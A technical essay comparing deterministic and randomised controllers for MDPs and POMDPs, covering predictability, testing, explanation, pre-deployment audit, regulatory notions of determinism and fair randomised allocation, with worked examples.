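# Deterministic and randomised controllers: predictability, testing, explanation and audit before deployment

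## Controllers, memory and randomness

A controller is the rule by which a machine picks its next action from what it has observed. Researchers also call it a policy, and game theorists call it a strategy. Some controllers always take the same action after the same observations, while others draw the action from a probability distribution. Designers of a machine that will be audited before use must decide whether to let it choose by chance. Some researchers who build controllers automatically are wary of randomness because, they argue, it makes a controller harder to predict and therefore harder to test and explain. Whether they are right depends on where the chance in a system comes from, and on what "predict", "test" and "explain" mean.

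### The machine and its surroundings

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the controller picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The controller sees the current state, so the effect of an action can be uncertain but the state itself is not.

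Real sensors rarely reveal the exact state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the controller sees only an observation, and several states may share the same observation. The model adds a set $Z$ of observations and a function $O$ that maps each state $s$ to its observation $O(s)$. Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation be random. Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues (2020), in *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs*, use the simpler version with exactly one observation per state, and note that the general case reduces to it.

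A classical result is that every finite MDP has an optimal controller that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan restate this result in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* and show that it fails for POMDPs. A controller that observes the full state and maximises a single reward therefore gains nothing by randomising, but randomising may help when its sensors cannot distinguish some states or when it must meet several objectives at once.

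### Kinds of controller

Let $h_t = (z_1, a_1, z_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, z_t)$ be the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, and let $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ be the probability that the controller takes action $a$ after that history. A controller is deterministic if every such probability is 0 or 1, and randomised (many papers say "stochastic") otherwise. A memoryless controller uses only the latest observation in the history, so $\pi(a \mid h_t) = \pi(a \mid z_t)$.

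A finite-state controller remembers some of its history, but not all of it. It has a fixed set $N$ of memory states and starts in one of them, $n_0$. One table, $\gamma(n, z)$, gives the action for the current memory state $n$ and observation $z$, and a second, $\delta(n, z)$, gives the next memory state. Computer scientists call this a Mealy machine. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) describes it as the classical representation of a strategy, and researchers usually measure a strategy's memory by counting the machine's states. A controller with one state has no memory, and one with two states has one bit. Designers can also put probabilities in the tables to make a randomised finite-state controller.

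Memory and randomness are separate matters. The forum post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* describes a problem with two actions, A and B, in which a fair coin is the best memoryless controller. One reader asked whether the sequence ABABAB wasn't both deterministic and basically optimal. The reply was that it is deterministic but not memoryless. To alternate, a controller has to keep track of which action comes next, and Singh and colleagues count even elapsed time as memory. In *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) call a controller periodic with period $L$ if it cycles through $L$ fixed rules in order, so ABABAB has period 2.

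Once a designer has fixed the controller, no choices remain in the model. What is left is a purely probabilistic process, the induced Markov chain. For a memoryless controller its transition probabilities are

$$P_\pi(s, s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid O(s)) \, T(s, a, s').$$

For a deterministic finite-state controller, each state of the chain is a pair $(s, n)$ of a world state $s$ and a memory state $n$. The chain moves from $(s, n)$ to $(s', n')$ with probability $T(s, \gamma(n, O(s)), s')$ if $n' = \delta(n, O(s))$, and with probability 0 otherwise.

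The first formula multiplies the controller's probabilities by the environment's, and the two can't be told apart in the product. Winterer and colleagues find the probability $x_s$ of ever reaching a target from state $s$ by setting $x_s = 1$ for target states, $x_s = 0$ for states with no path to the target, and $x_s = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s, s') \, x_{s'}$ for the rest, then solving the equations. Probabilistic model checking does this by computer for much larger models and more complicated properties. It works for randomised controllers too, as long as the model of the environment is right.

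### A corridor with three cells

One example is a corridor of three cells with the goal in the middle. A robot starts at the left or right end with equal probability, and the two ends look alike to its sensors. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it bumps into a wall. The run stops when it reaches the goal. Kaelbling and colleagues use a very similar problem, with four cells in a row and the goal in the third.

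The robot gets the same observation everywhere before it reaches the goal, so the only deterministic memoryless controllers are "always go right" and "always go left". "Always go right" reaches the goal in one step from the left end, but from the right end it pushes against the wall forever. The equations give $x_{\text{left}} = 1$ and $x_{\text{right}} = 0$, so it succeeds half the time, and "always go left" does no better. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that deterministic mappings from observations to actions tend to get stuck in loops, such as this robot's repeated push against the wall.

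If the robot instead tosses a fair coin at every step, it has probability ½ of reaching the goal on each toss, from either end. The probability $x$ that it eventually reaches the goal satisfies $x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x$, so $x = 1$. The expected number of steps $e$ satisfies $e = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e$, so $e = 2$. The probability of needing more than $k$ steps is $2^{-k}$, so about one run in a thousand takes more than ten steps, and no fixed step limit covers every run.

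The coin need not be fair. If it comes up "right" with probability $p$, the average number of steps is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{1-p}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2p(1-p)},$$

which is smallest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. But any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 gets the robot to the goal in the end. Winterer and colleagues give a small POMDP with the same pattern, in which deterministic memoryless controllers reach the target with probability at most 0.5 and any mixture of the two actions reaches it with probability 1.

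The third controller has one bit of memory and uses no randomness. It goes right in memory state $n_0$ and left in $n_1$, and switches state after each step. It needs one step from the left end and two from the right end, where it bumps into the wall before turning round. The average is therefore 1.5 steps and the maximum is 2. No controller can beat that average, because none can tell the ends apart before the first move, so the first move is wrong half the time. One bit is enough because a failed move to the right shows that the robot is at the right end.

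Two test runs, one from each end, show everything this controller can do. The two lines of algebra above completely describe the behaviour of the coin-flipping controller, but no number of test runs can show all of it.

### Chance in the environment and chance in the controller

The only chance event outside the controller in the corridor is which end the robot starts from. Most environments have many more, such as gusts of wind, sensor faults and the actions of other people. These events affect every controller, deterministic or randomised, whereas the designer deliberately adds any randomness in the controller itself.

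To see how the two interact, suppose the robot's moves are unreliable. In the four-cell example of Kaelbling and colleagues a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. The same rule changes the three-cell corridor like this:

| Controller | Mean steps, reliable moves | Runs over 10 steps, reliable moves | Mean steps, unreliable moves | Runs over 10 steps, unreliable moves |
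|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | no finite mean | 1 in 2 | 5.6 | about 1 in 6 |
| Fair coin | 2 | 1 in 1,024 | 2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Right, left, right, … | 1.5 | none | 1.65 | about 6 in a million |

The coin's figures don't change, because a random direction that is sometimes reversed is still random. "Always go right" now arrives eventually, since the slips supply the randomness that the controller lacks. The alternating controller is still deterministic and still the best of the three, but it no longer guarantees arrival within two steps. Nine runs in a hundred now take longer, there is no upper limit on the length of a run, and two test runs no longer show everything that can happen.

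Determinism still has an advantage when a tester also fixes the environment's chance events. A scenario is a test situation in which the starting end and every slip are decided in advance. In a given scenario, the alternating controller produces the same run every time, whereas the coin-tossing controller can produce many different runs, so a tester who has watched one has not seen the others. This advantage is much narrower than a guarantee that the machine always behaves the same way.

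### Repeatable, predictable, testable, explainable

A deterministic controller is guaranteed to be predictable only to someone with full knowledge of its initial conditions, though people often treat determinism and predictability as one property. In *Determinism and autonomy in the National Airspace System*, a paper on autonomous aircraft in US airspace, Neidhoefer and colleagues (2007) define ideal determinism as the ability to work out a system's outputs exactly from full knowledge of its initial conditions, and say that this corresponds to the more general notion of predictability. An examiner seldom has that knowledge, and without it at least four properties need to be distinguished.

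A controller is repeatable if the same input always leads to the same action. For a controller with memory, "input" means the whole history. Deterministic controllers are repeatable by definition, unlike randomised ones.

A controller is predictable if a person can say what it will do. A deterministic controller with a million memory states and no pattern in its tables is perfectly repeatable, but no one could say what it will do next without running it. "What it will do" can mean the next action or the eventual result. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes the second view and defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators such as performance and safety. In the corridor with reliable moves, the two senses favour different controllers. Anyone can name the next action of "always go right", but it has only an even chance of ever arriving. The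 coin is certain to arrive, and anyone can work out how long it takes on average, even though its next action is unpredictable.

A controller is testable if a feasible number of trials can settle whether it meets a requirement. Randomness is not the only thing that affects testability. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC list non-determinism among the features that make AI-based systems hard to test, but the main difficulty that ISO/IEC (2020) name in their guidelines on the subject is the "test oracle problem", in which testers often cannot determine what the correct result of a test would be. This problem can be as bad for a deterministic controller as for a randomised one.

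A controller is explainable if a person can give an understandable reason for what it does. The ISO/IEC (2022) terminology standard lists explainability and predictability separately, and the corridor example shows a reason to do so. The rule behind the coin is easy to explain: the ends look alike, so the robot tries both directions. But nothing beyond the toss explains why it went left on the third step. In the million-state table, each action has an exact cause, an entry in a particular row, but that entry doesn't help a person understand the action. Randour writes that simplicity correlates strongly with explainability, and that researchers often see controllers with neither memory nor randomness as the simplest kind. That is plausible as a tendency, but the two simplest controllers in the corridor each fail half the time.

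### What an audit before deployment tries to establish

An audit is an examination, by someone other than the builder, of whether a controller meets stated requirements. In the ISO/IEC terminology standard, verification and validation come before deployment in the life of an AI system, and monitoring comes after. According to a newer specification from ISO/IEC (2025), an overview of testing AI systems, testers should start from the risks a system poses and match the tests to them. An auditor working before deployment has no record of the machine in use, and must reach a justified conclusion about future runs from a model, a set of test runs and whatever the builder can explain.

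How much of a problem the controller's own randomness causes depends on how the requirement is worded. Suppose the corridor robot must reach the goal within two steps in every run. If its moves are reliable, the alternating controller passes, as two tests are enough to show, and the coin-flipping controller fails. If the requirement is instead that at least 99.9 per cent of runs finish within ten steps, the coin-flipping controller also passes, at 99.902 per cent. An auditor with a trustworthy model can confirm this by calculation, but one with only test runs will need a great many of them. If the moves are unreliable, no controller can meet the two-step requirement.

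## The case for deterministic controllers

Researchers who automatically build controllers for POMDPs wrote in 2023 that "randomised policies limit predictability, which hampers testing and explainability". They meant this as a drawback of rival methods that search for randomised controllers, and they gave no evidence for it. Their experiments measured the controllers' performance and size, not how easy the controllers were to test or explain. They also objected to one family of deterministic policies, which must track a probability for each possible state and do floating-point arithmetic to choose an action. So they did not think that determinism alone makes a controller easy to analyse.

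A year earlier, the predecessor of that work, *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022), made the narrower claim that deterministic controllers behave reproducibly, which helps with debugging. It presented this as an extra benefit, after a computational one. Finding the best deterministic finite-state controller is NP-complete, meaning that it is hard to solve although a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. Finding the best randomised one is ETR-complete, meaning that it amounts to finding real numbers that satisfy a set of polynomial equations and inequalities, which is at least as hard.

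McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues for determinism in constrained MDPs, where the controller maximises reward while keeping a cost within a budget. The usual methods produce randomised controllers that meet the budget on average, and McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random or runs out of fuel. McMahan calls deterministic policies "inherently predictable". Standard methods find the best randomised controller efficiently, whereas finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. McMahan nevertheless develops a new algorithm that gets close to the best deterministic controller, so computational convenience can't be the whole reason for preferring determinism.

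The two faults in McMahan's car have different causes. The lane changes come from random draws, but the empty tank comes from a budget that holds only on average, so a deterministic car can run out of fuel too. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and a fixed route uses 8 litres in light traffic and 14 in heavy traffic, which occurs one day in four. Average consumption is 9.5 litres, which is within the budget, but the car runs dry whenever traffic is heavy. A car that chooses between two routes at random never runs dry if neither route ever takes more than 9 litres. McMahan treats a stricter budget, one that holds in every run, as a separate remedy. The remaining question is what is wrong with the lane changes.

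### Reproducing a failure

If a deterministic controller fails a test, it will fail in the same way every time engineers repeat the scenario, so they can stop the run at any step, change one thing and try again. The coin-tossing robot in the three-cell corridor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking more than ten steps. An engineer who saw this once would need about a thousand reruns, on average, to see it again, unless someone had recorded the tosses.

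The best evidence that repeatable tests matter comes from ordinary software, where engineers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python* (Groce and Holmes, 2020) reports that flaky tests lead developers to waste time investigating correct code, and that developers often ignore the failures and so miss serious faults. They also run the tests several times, which delays changes. The paper cites measurements by Gao and colleagues, who found that the number of lines of code covered by a single test could differ by up to 184 between runs, and that false alarm rates reached 96 per cent.

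Chance failures also make tests harder to simplify. Engineers often simplify a failing test with a program that tries shorter versions and keeps any that still fail. The program can keep a version that failed only by luck, and it can't go back. Groce and Holmes often saw this turn a test that failed almost every time into one that failed only once in 10 to 20 runs. In machine learning, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that randomness in defences for classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) made those defences harder to evaluate.

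This is good evidence, but it only partly applies to randomised controllers. Much of the nondeterminism that Groce and Holmes discuss is unintended and comes from sources such as the timing of parallel processes or the layout of memory, whereas the designer of a randomised controller knows exactly where the random draws occur. Randomness in the environment can also make a failure as hard to reproduce as randomness in the controller can. When the robot's moves are unreliable, the alternating controller takes more than ten steps about six times in a million, so an engineer who reran it would need well over 100,000 runs, on average, to see that again. Determinism helps here only if the tester can also replay the slips, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible on a road.

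Groce and Holmes show that repeatability is valuable, which is only part of what the 2023 sentence claims. They call a system deterministic if its observable behaviour repeats at some chosen level of detail. Their evidence is not about prediction, and they remark that people write complex software because they cannot predict what it will do.

### Checking a repair

After a repair, engineers run the old and new versions of the controller on the same scenarios. If both versions are deterministic, every difference in behaviour is an effect of the change, whereas some differences between randomised versions are due to chance.

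Suppose the old version of a controller fails 3 tests out of 100 and the new one fails 1. If both versions are deterministic and the scenarios are fixed, the new version fails in two fewer scenarios, and engineers can see which scenarios each version fails. With randomised controllers, the difference may be due to chance. Even if both versions fail 2 per cent of the time, the new one will fail at least two fewer tests than the old one in about one comparison in five.

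However, the comparison is exact only for the scenarios in the test set. A repair can remove known failures and create others in untested situations, and determinism does not reveal them.

### Coordinating with other people and machines

Other drivers have to anticipate what a car will do. McMahan lists coordination between several agents as a strength of deterministic policies, and supports this with a citation rather than an experiment.

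The argument is strongest for machines programmed with each other's rules. If two delivery robots meet head-on and both always keep to their own right, they always pass. If each picks a side by tossing a fair coin, they block each other half the time. But a badly chosen deterministic rule would make them block each other every time, so the benefit comes from a shared convention, and determinism is only one part of that.

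People on the road know much less about the machine. Let $w$ be what a bystander has witnessed and $h$ the history of the car's own observations and actions. The probability that the bystander should give to action $a$ is

$$\Pr(a \mid w) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid w)\, \pi(a \mid h).$$

For a deterministic car every $\pi(a \mid h)$ is 0 or 1, but the sum can still be anything in between, because many histories may fit what the bystander saw. If the car changes lanes because of a sensor reading that no one else can see, the drivers around it can predict the change no better than if it had tossed a coin. A car that decides at random but signals three seconds beforehand is easier to drive beside than a deterministic car that doesn't signal. McMahan's example is alarming mostly because one imagines the car changing lanes without warning or reason, which a deterministic car can also do.

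### Treating like cases alike

Some objections to randomness are about fairness. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (2019), Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta write that practitioners may object to randomised classifiers on ethical grounds, or because such classifiers are hard to debug, test and visualise. One can think of a classifier as a controller that makes a single decision, such as whether to approve a loan. They also cite the principle that similar individuals should receive similar outcomes, which a randomised classifier can violate by giving the same person different answers to the same application.

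A deterministic classifier always treats identical cases identically, but it can still violate the principle by treating similar cases differently. It could approve an applicant who earns £30,000 and refuse one who earns £30,001, for no reason anyone could give. Cotter and colleagues therefore argue that a classifier's decisions also need to be smooth and consistent with one another, a property they loosely call "orderliness".

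They also point out that people often accept a lottery as fair if they think the mechanism is fair, whatever their own result. Suppose a school has 50 places and 100 applicants with identical applications. Under a deterministic rule based only on the applications, the school must admit all of them or none. A lottery fills the places and gives everyone the same chance. Whether this treats like cases alike depends on whether "treatment" means the chance or the result, which no experiment can settle.

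### Trying again

The strongest argument for determinism is that people can defeat a randomised controller by repeating an attempt until it works. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that rejects spam 99 per cent of the time. If the filter is randomised, a spammer can send hundreds of copies of one message and be confident that some will get through.

If each try has an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of getting past the filter, the probability that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

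$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 100$ this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, so a randomised filter with a 1 per cent chance of error on each try has a 63 per cent chance of erring at least once in 100 tries. With 300 tries the chance is 95 per cent. A deterministic filter that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of spam messages gives the same verdict on every copy of a message, so a spammer with one message has a 1 per cent chance of success however many copies they send.

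The 63 per cent figure is based on every spam message having the same 1 per cent chance of getting through on each try, which is the worst case for a given average error rate. If half of all spam messages had a 2 per cent chance and the other half had none, the average would still be 1 per cent, but at least one of 100 copies of a randomly chosen message would get through only 43 per cent of the time. If the filter always accepted a few spam messages and always rejected the rest, repeating a message would not help the spammer, and the filter would in effect be deterministic.

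Determinism doesn't give complete protection either. Cotter and colleagues note that if a deterministic filter's verdicts vary erratically between slight variants of a message, a spammer can defeat it by sending many variants. The protection comes from giving the same answer to all requests that are essentially the same, so orderliness matters here too.

The coin-tossing robot in the corridor gets free by the same arithmetic, since each toss is a new attempt. Whether repeated chances are good or bad depends on who benefits from a single success. Designers should worry about repeated chances where attempts are easy to make and the person making them wants something the controller ought to refuse.

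### What regulators mean by "deterministic"

Supporters of determinism can also appeal to the practice of safety-critical industries, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. On their measure of outcome consistency, an agent that succeeds at a task with probability $p$ scores $(2p - 1)^2$, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails at the task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They measure separately whether the agent takes similar actions from run to run because, they argue, varying action sequences complicate compliance auditing. Given enough time, the corridor robot with the coin would score 1 for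 outcome consistency but score poorly for consistency of actions.

Rabanser and colleagues assert the point about auditing without testing it. They treat predictability as a separate property, defined as whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. They support the importance of consistency partly with examples from aviation and nuclear power, where they write that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically. Regulators do use the word "deterministic", but they don't always mean that a controller must choose the same action every time.

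The nuclear documents are the most explicit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and its review guidance lists deterministic behaviour as one of four fundamental principles for digital control systems, alongside redundancy, independence, and diversity and defence in depth. However, the NRC's definitions of deterministic behaviour differ. *Review Process for Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2015), a draft guide for NRC reviewers, defines a system as deterministic if the delay between stimulus and response has a guaranteed maximum and minimum. This definition restricts only timing, so a controller that chose its actions at random would meet it if it always responded within fixed time limits.

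NRC staff used a stricter definition in a 2025 safety evaluation of a reactor designed by NuScale. Under it, a safety system should produce the same outputs for the same sequence of inputs, within well-defined time limits. The coin would fail this test, but a deterministic finite-state controller could pass, because the definition refers to the sequence of inputs and so allows for memory. The staff also wanted outputs to follow from inputs through "known relationships" among the system's states, which is a stronger requirement than repeatability. They also checked traceability by confirming that each item in the basis for the design led back to a safety analysis, a design document or a regulatory requirement.

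It doesn't ban randomness outright. The NRC's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015), also a draft, advises designers to avoid "non-deterministic computation" because it can cause timing problems, and lists it with practices such as interrupts and multitasking. If the reviewers allow such a practice, the applicant should explain how it will control the risk. Both drafts belong to a non-binding review plan, but an applicant that departs from the plan must show that its alternative is acceptable.

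These rules support deterministic controllers in general less than they seem to. A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a measured value crosses a set limit. Randomising would not help it do this, so it loses nothing by having to produce identical outputs. A robot that can't tell two places apart, however, may benefit from randomising. The reviewers also don't think that repeatable behaviour makes a digital system easy to test. The NRC guide warns that minor errors can make digital systems behave unexpectedly, so good results on a sample of inputs do not generally show how the system will behave on the rest. Its reviewers therefore rely largely on evidence that the developers followed a disciplined process.

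Aviation's rules for machine learning are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), this was the first of two proposals, and the agency planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular branches of aviation. Earlier EASA guidance develops three ideas: learning assurance, explainability and ethics-based assessment. These concern how developers build a system, whether people can understand it and whether its use is acceptable, which is closer to traceability than to a demand for identical outputs.

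The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, lists limits to human comprehension of machine-learning behaviour as one challenge, given its "stochastic origin" and the complexity of the models. "Origin" most naturally refers to training, which typically starts from random values and uses random samples of data. A network trained this way can be completely deterministic in use, and the CAA's concern would still apply to it, so the passage does not clearly support the claim that randomness in a controller's operation hampers explanation.

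Rabanser and colleagues write that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires deterministic execution in conventional flight software, but they cite a document from SAE International, an engineering standards body, rather than one of the regulator's own rules. "Deterministic execution" could also mean that a program runs its steps in a fixed order and time, as in the NRC's timing definition, which would not restrict how the program chooses an action. For cars, they cite a 2018 ISO standard as an example of safety-critical practice, but they describe tests of how vehicles respond to sensor failures and extreme conditions. A randomised controller could meet that requirement for robustness.

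### Evidence and intuition

The argument about repeated attempts is arithmetic, so it needs no experiment. It holds wherever attempts are independent and take little effort. Measurements from ordinary software support the arguments about reproducing failures and checking repairs, at least where testers also control the environment. The claims about coordination and random lane changes are still intuitions. They are reasonable, but they seem to arise as much from behaviour being unexplained or unsignalled as from its being random. Treating like cases alike is a moral principle, and people who accept lotteries already make exceptions to it.

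Explainability is the least supported of the claimed advantages of deterministic controllers. Every action of such a controller has an exact cause, which would matter to an investigator after an accident. But people may not find that cause easy to understand, and the 2023 paper did not test whether they understand deterministic controllers better than randomised ones.

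## The case for randomised controllers

Randomising gains nothing in the simplest case, with one reward and a fully visible state, so any argument for it has to rest on something absent from that case. The argument for randomising the corridor robot rested on its poor sensors. Other designers randomise because they face a budget, an opponent or more deserving applicants than places, because they want to learn from past decisions, or because they do not fully trust the reward they wrote down.

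### Budgets that hold on average

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with reward 10 and cost 4, or a slow route, with reward 4 and no cost. Its expected cost may not exceed 2. Always taking the fast route would exceed this limit, so the best deterministic controller always takes the slow route, for a reward of 4. If the robot instead takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected cost is $4p$ and its expected reward is $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$. The limit allows any $p$ up to ½, so the robot does best by choosing between the routes with a fair coin, which gives an expected reward of 7.

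A randomised controller can achieve trade-offs that lie between those of two deterministic controllers. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three actions and two goals. The first action reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal 2. The second reaches goal 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches goal 1. The third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. No single action meets a requirement of at least 0.55 for goal 1 and 0.25 for goal 2, but tossing a fair coin to choose between the first and the third gives exactly those probabilities. When the goals are states to be reached, deterministic memoryless controllers can achieve the corners of the trade-off curve, so a designer needs to randomise only if none of the corners is acceptable.

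One objection is that randomising by coin flip meets the budget only on average. Half of the delivery robot's runs cost 4, twice the limit. A budget that applied to every run would rule this out, and McMahan also considers a stricter "anytime" budget, which limits the running total at every moment. The stricter limit matters when a machine can recover some of its costs. A car that burns 14 litres and takes on 6 uses 8 litres net, which is within a 10-litre budget, but if the petrol station is near the end of the route, the car runs out of fuel before reaching it.

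Under either of the stricter budgets the robot must take the slow route, so tossing a coin no longer helps. The same holds for any controller that observes the full state and tracks how much of its budget it has used. Every action it might draw has to be safe whatever happens next, so it can simply take the best safe action every time. The argument for randomising is therefore only as strong as the case for limiting an average. Limiting an average is sensible for the total emissions of a large fleet, but a poor choice for the fuel in one tank.

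The argument is weaker still if the robot makes the trip every day, because it can simply alternate between the routes. It then averages 7 at a cost of 2 per trip, as it does with the coin, but needs only one bit of memory and no randomness. The total cost also varies less, since ten alternating trips cost exactly 20, whereas ten trips decided by coin toss cost more than 20 in total 38 per cent of the time. The coin does something that no deterministic rule can only when there is a single trip, and a customer making one trip may well find an average little comfort.

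### Opponents

Predictability is a weakness when someone is trying to exploit the controller. Bowling and Veloso (2011) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*. A player who always makes the same choice loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. In the game's only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both players choose each move with probability ⅓. If the rules allowed only deterministic strategies, there would be no equilibrium, because one player could always gain by switching.

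Patrols raise the same problem, although the best probabilities are rarely equal. Suppose one guard protects two sites. An attack does 6 units of damage at site A or 4 at site B if the site is unguarded, and none if it is guarded. The attacker has watched long enough to know the guard's rule, but cannot see where the guard is tonight before striking. If the guard stands at A with probability $p$, an attack on A does $6(1-p)$ on average and an attack on B does $4p$. The guard does best by making these averages equal, which gives $p = 0.6$ and an expected damage of 2.4 wherever the attacker strikes.

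| Guard's rule | Attacker's best reply | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | Attack B | 4 |
| Always at B | Attack A | 6 |
| A and B on alternate nights | Attack the unguarded site | 5 |
| At A with probability 0.5 | Attack A | 3 |
| At A with probability 0.6 | Either site | 2.4 |

The attacker's equilibrium strategy is to attack A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, which makes the guard's two positions equally good. The figure of 5 for alternation assumes that the attacker cannot choose the night. An attacker who can wait for a night when the guard is at B does 6 units of damage every time. Alternation was as good as the coin on the delivery routes, where the constraint was a budget, but here it is worse than never moving because an opponent can learn the pattern.

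In 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began to apply this reasoning with ARMOR, a program built by researchers at the University of Southern California. It randomised where vehicle checkpoints were set up and which routes dog patrols took, giving more weight to more valuable targets, as the guard in the example does. Attacks on airports are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that such a schedule works, so the case for it rests mainly on the game theory.

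Other researchers make unpredictability itself the goal. In *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) consider a machine on a mission in hostile surroundings, where an observer tries to infer its future positions from its past ones. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which for a random choice with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. Their method looks for a finite-state controller that maximises the entropy of the whole sequence of states while keeping the expected reward above a threshold.

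The delivery robot illustrates the trade-off if we ignore its costs. Suppose it must earn at least 8 on average, and its route should otherwise be as unpredictable as possible to an observer. It must then take the fast route with probability at least ⅔, which limits the entropy to 0.92 bits. If it must earn at least 9.4, the minimum probability rises to 0.9 and the maximum entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

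Savas and colleagues prove that a machine with imperfect sensors can never achieve more entropy than it could with perfect ones. They also show that, for some ways of updating memory, controllers with more memory states can achieve higher entropy. So memory sometimes complements randomness rather than replacing it.

However, the most unpredictable controller isn't always the safest. In the patrol game, the 50–50 rule has the highest entropy but does worse than the 60–40 rule because it guards the valuable site too little. Maximising entropy is reasonable when the designer doesn't know what the opponent wants; otherwise, the designer should solve the game.

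#### What an auditor can still know

An auditor can know almost everything about the randomised guard, even though the attacker can't predict what it will do. Publishing the 60–40 rule would not make any attack more profitable, since the attacker in the example already knows it. Only tonight's draw has to stay secret. A deterministic schedule that looks random would protect the sites equally well until it leaked, but anyone who obtained a copy, perhaps from the auditor's files, could predict the guard's choice on every future night.

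The timing of the guard's random draw also matters. Bowling and Veloso distinguish a stochastic policy, which draws an action at each step, from a mixture of policies, which draws one deterministic policy at the start and keeps it. A mixture is easier to test once the draw has happened, but it fails against a watching opponent as soon as the opponent works out which policy was drawn. A guard who tossed a weighted coin on the first night and then stayed put would be as exploitable from the second night on as one who had never tossed it. Mixtures are also awkward to write down. With 3 actions and 10 states, a memoryless stochastic policy needs a table of 30 probabilities, whereas a mixture is a distribution over $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ deterministic policies.

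Randomising protects a target when an attacker has a lot to lose from a failed attempt. In the patrol example, a burglar who meets the guard probably doesn't get a second try. If the burglar could keep trying site A without penalty, he would succeed at least once in five attempts with probability $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$. Randomising can do harm when attackers lose little by failing. Randomness let a persistent attacker through in the spam example because a spammer loses nothing when the filter rejects a message.

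### Fair shares of scarce goods

Some goods cannot be divided, and often more people have a reasonable claim to them than can receive them. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that an algorithm which always gives such goods to the highest-scoring people is often unfair, even if it is accurate and unbiased.

Their first argument comes from the philosopher John Broome. In Broome's theory a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it, on grounds such as need or merit. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either of them outright overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives the loser at least a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". When claims differ, Broome favours a weighted lottery. If person $i$ has a claim of strength $c_i$, their chance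 of winning a single good is

$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

If one patient would survive a transplant with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.49, and these probabilities measure the strength of their claims to the kidney, a lottery weighted by those claims gives it to the second patient 49 times in 100.

Jain and colleagues accept that this can go too far. They cite an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker and illustrate it with two patients whose chances of survival are 0.99 and 0.01. A weighted lottery would give the kidney to the second patient one time in a hundred, which seems very unfair to the first. Compared with choosing the stronger patient outright, the lottery lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.0098, the same as for the earlier pair. Hooker's objection must therefore be about how much stronger one claim is than the other, rather than the average number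 of lives lost.

They propose a partial lottery. Suppose there are 20 places and 80 applicants. The 10 strongest applicants get places outright, and the next 20 enter a weighted lottery for the other 10. Expected utility here is the share of places that go to people who would benefit the decision-maker. In simulations, this kind of lottery lowered it by less than 0.05 across a range of selection rates.

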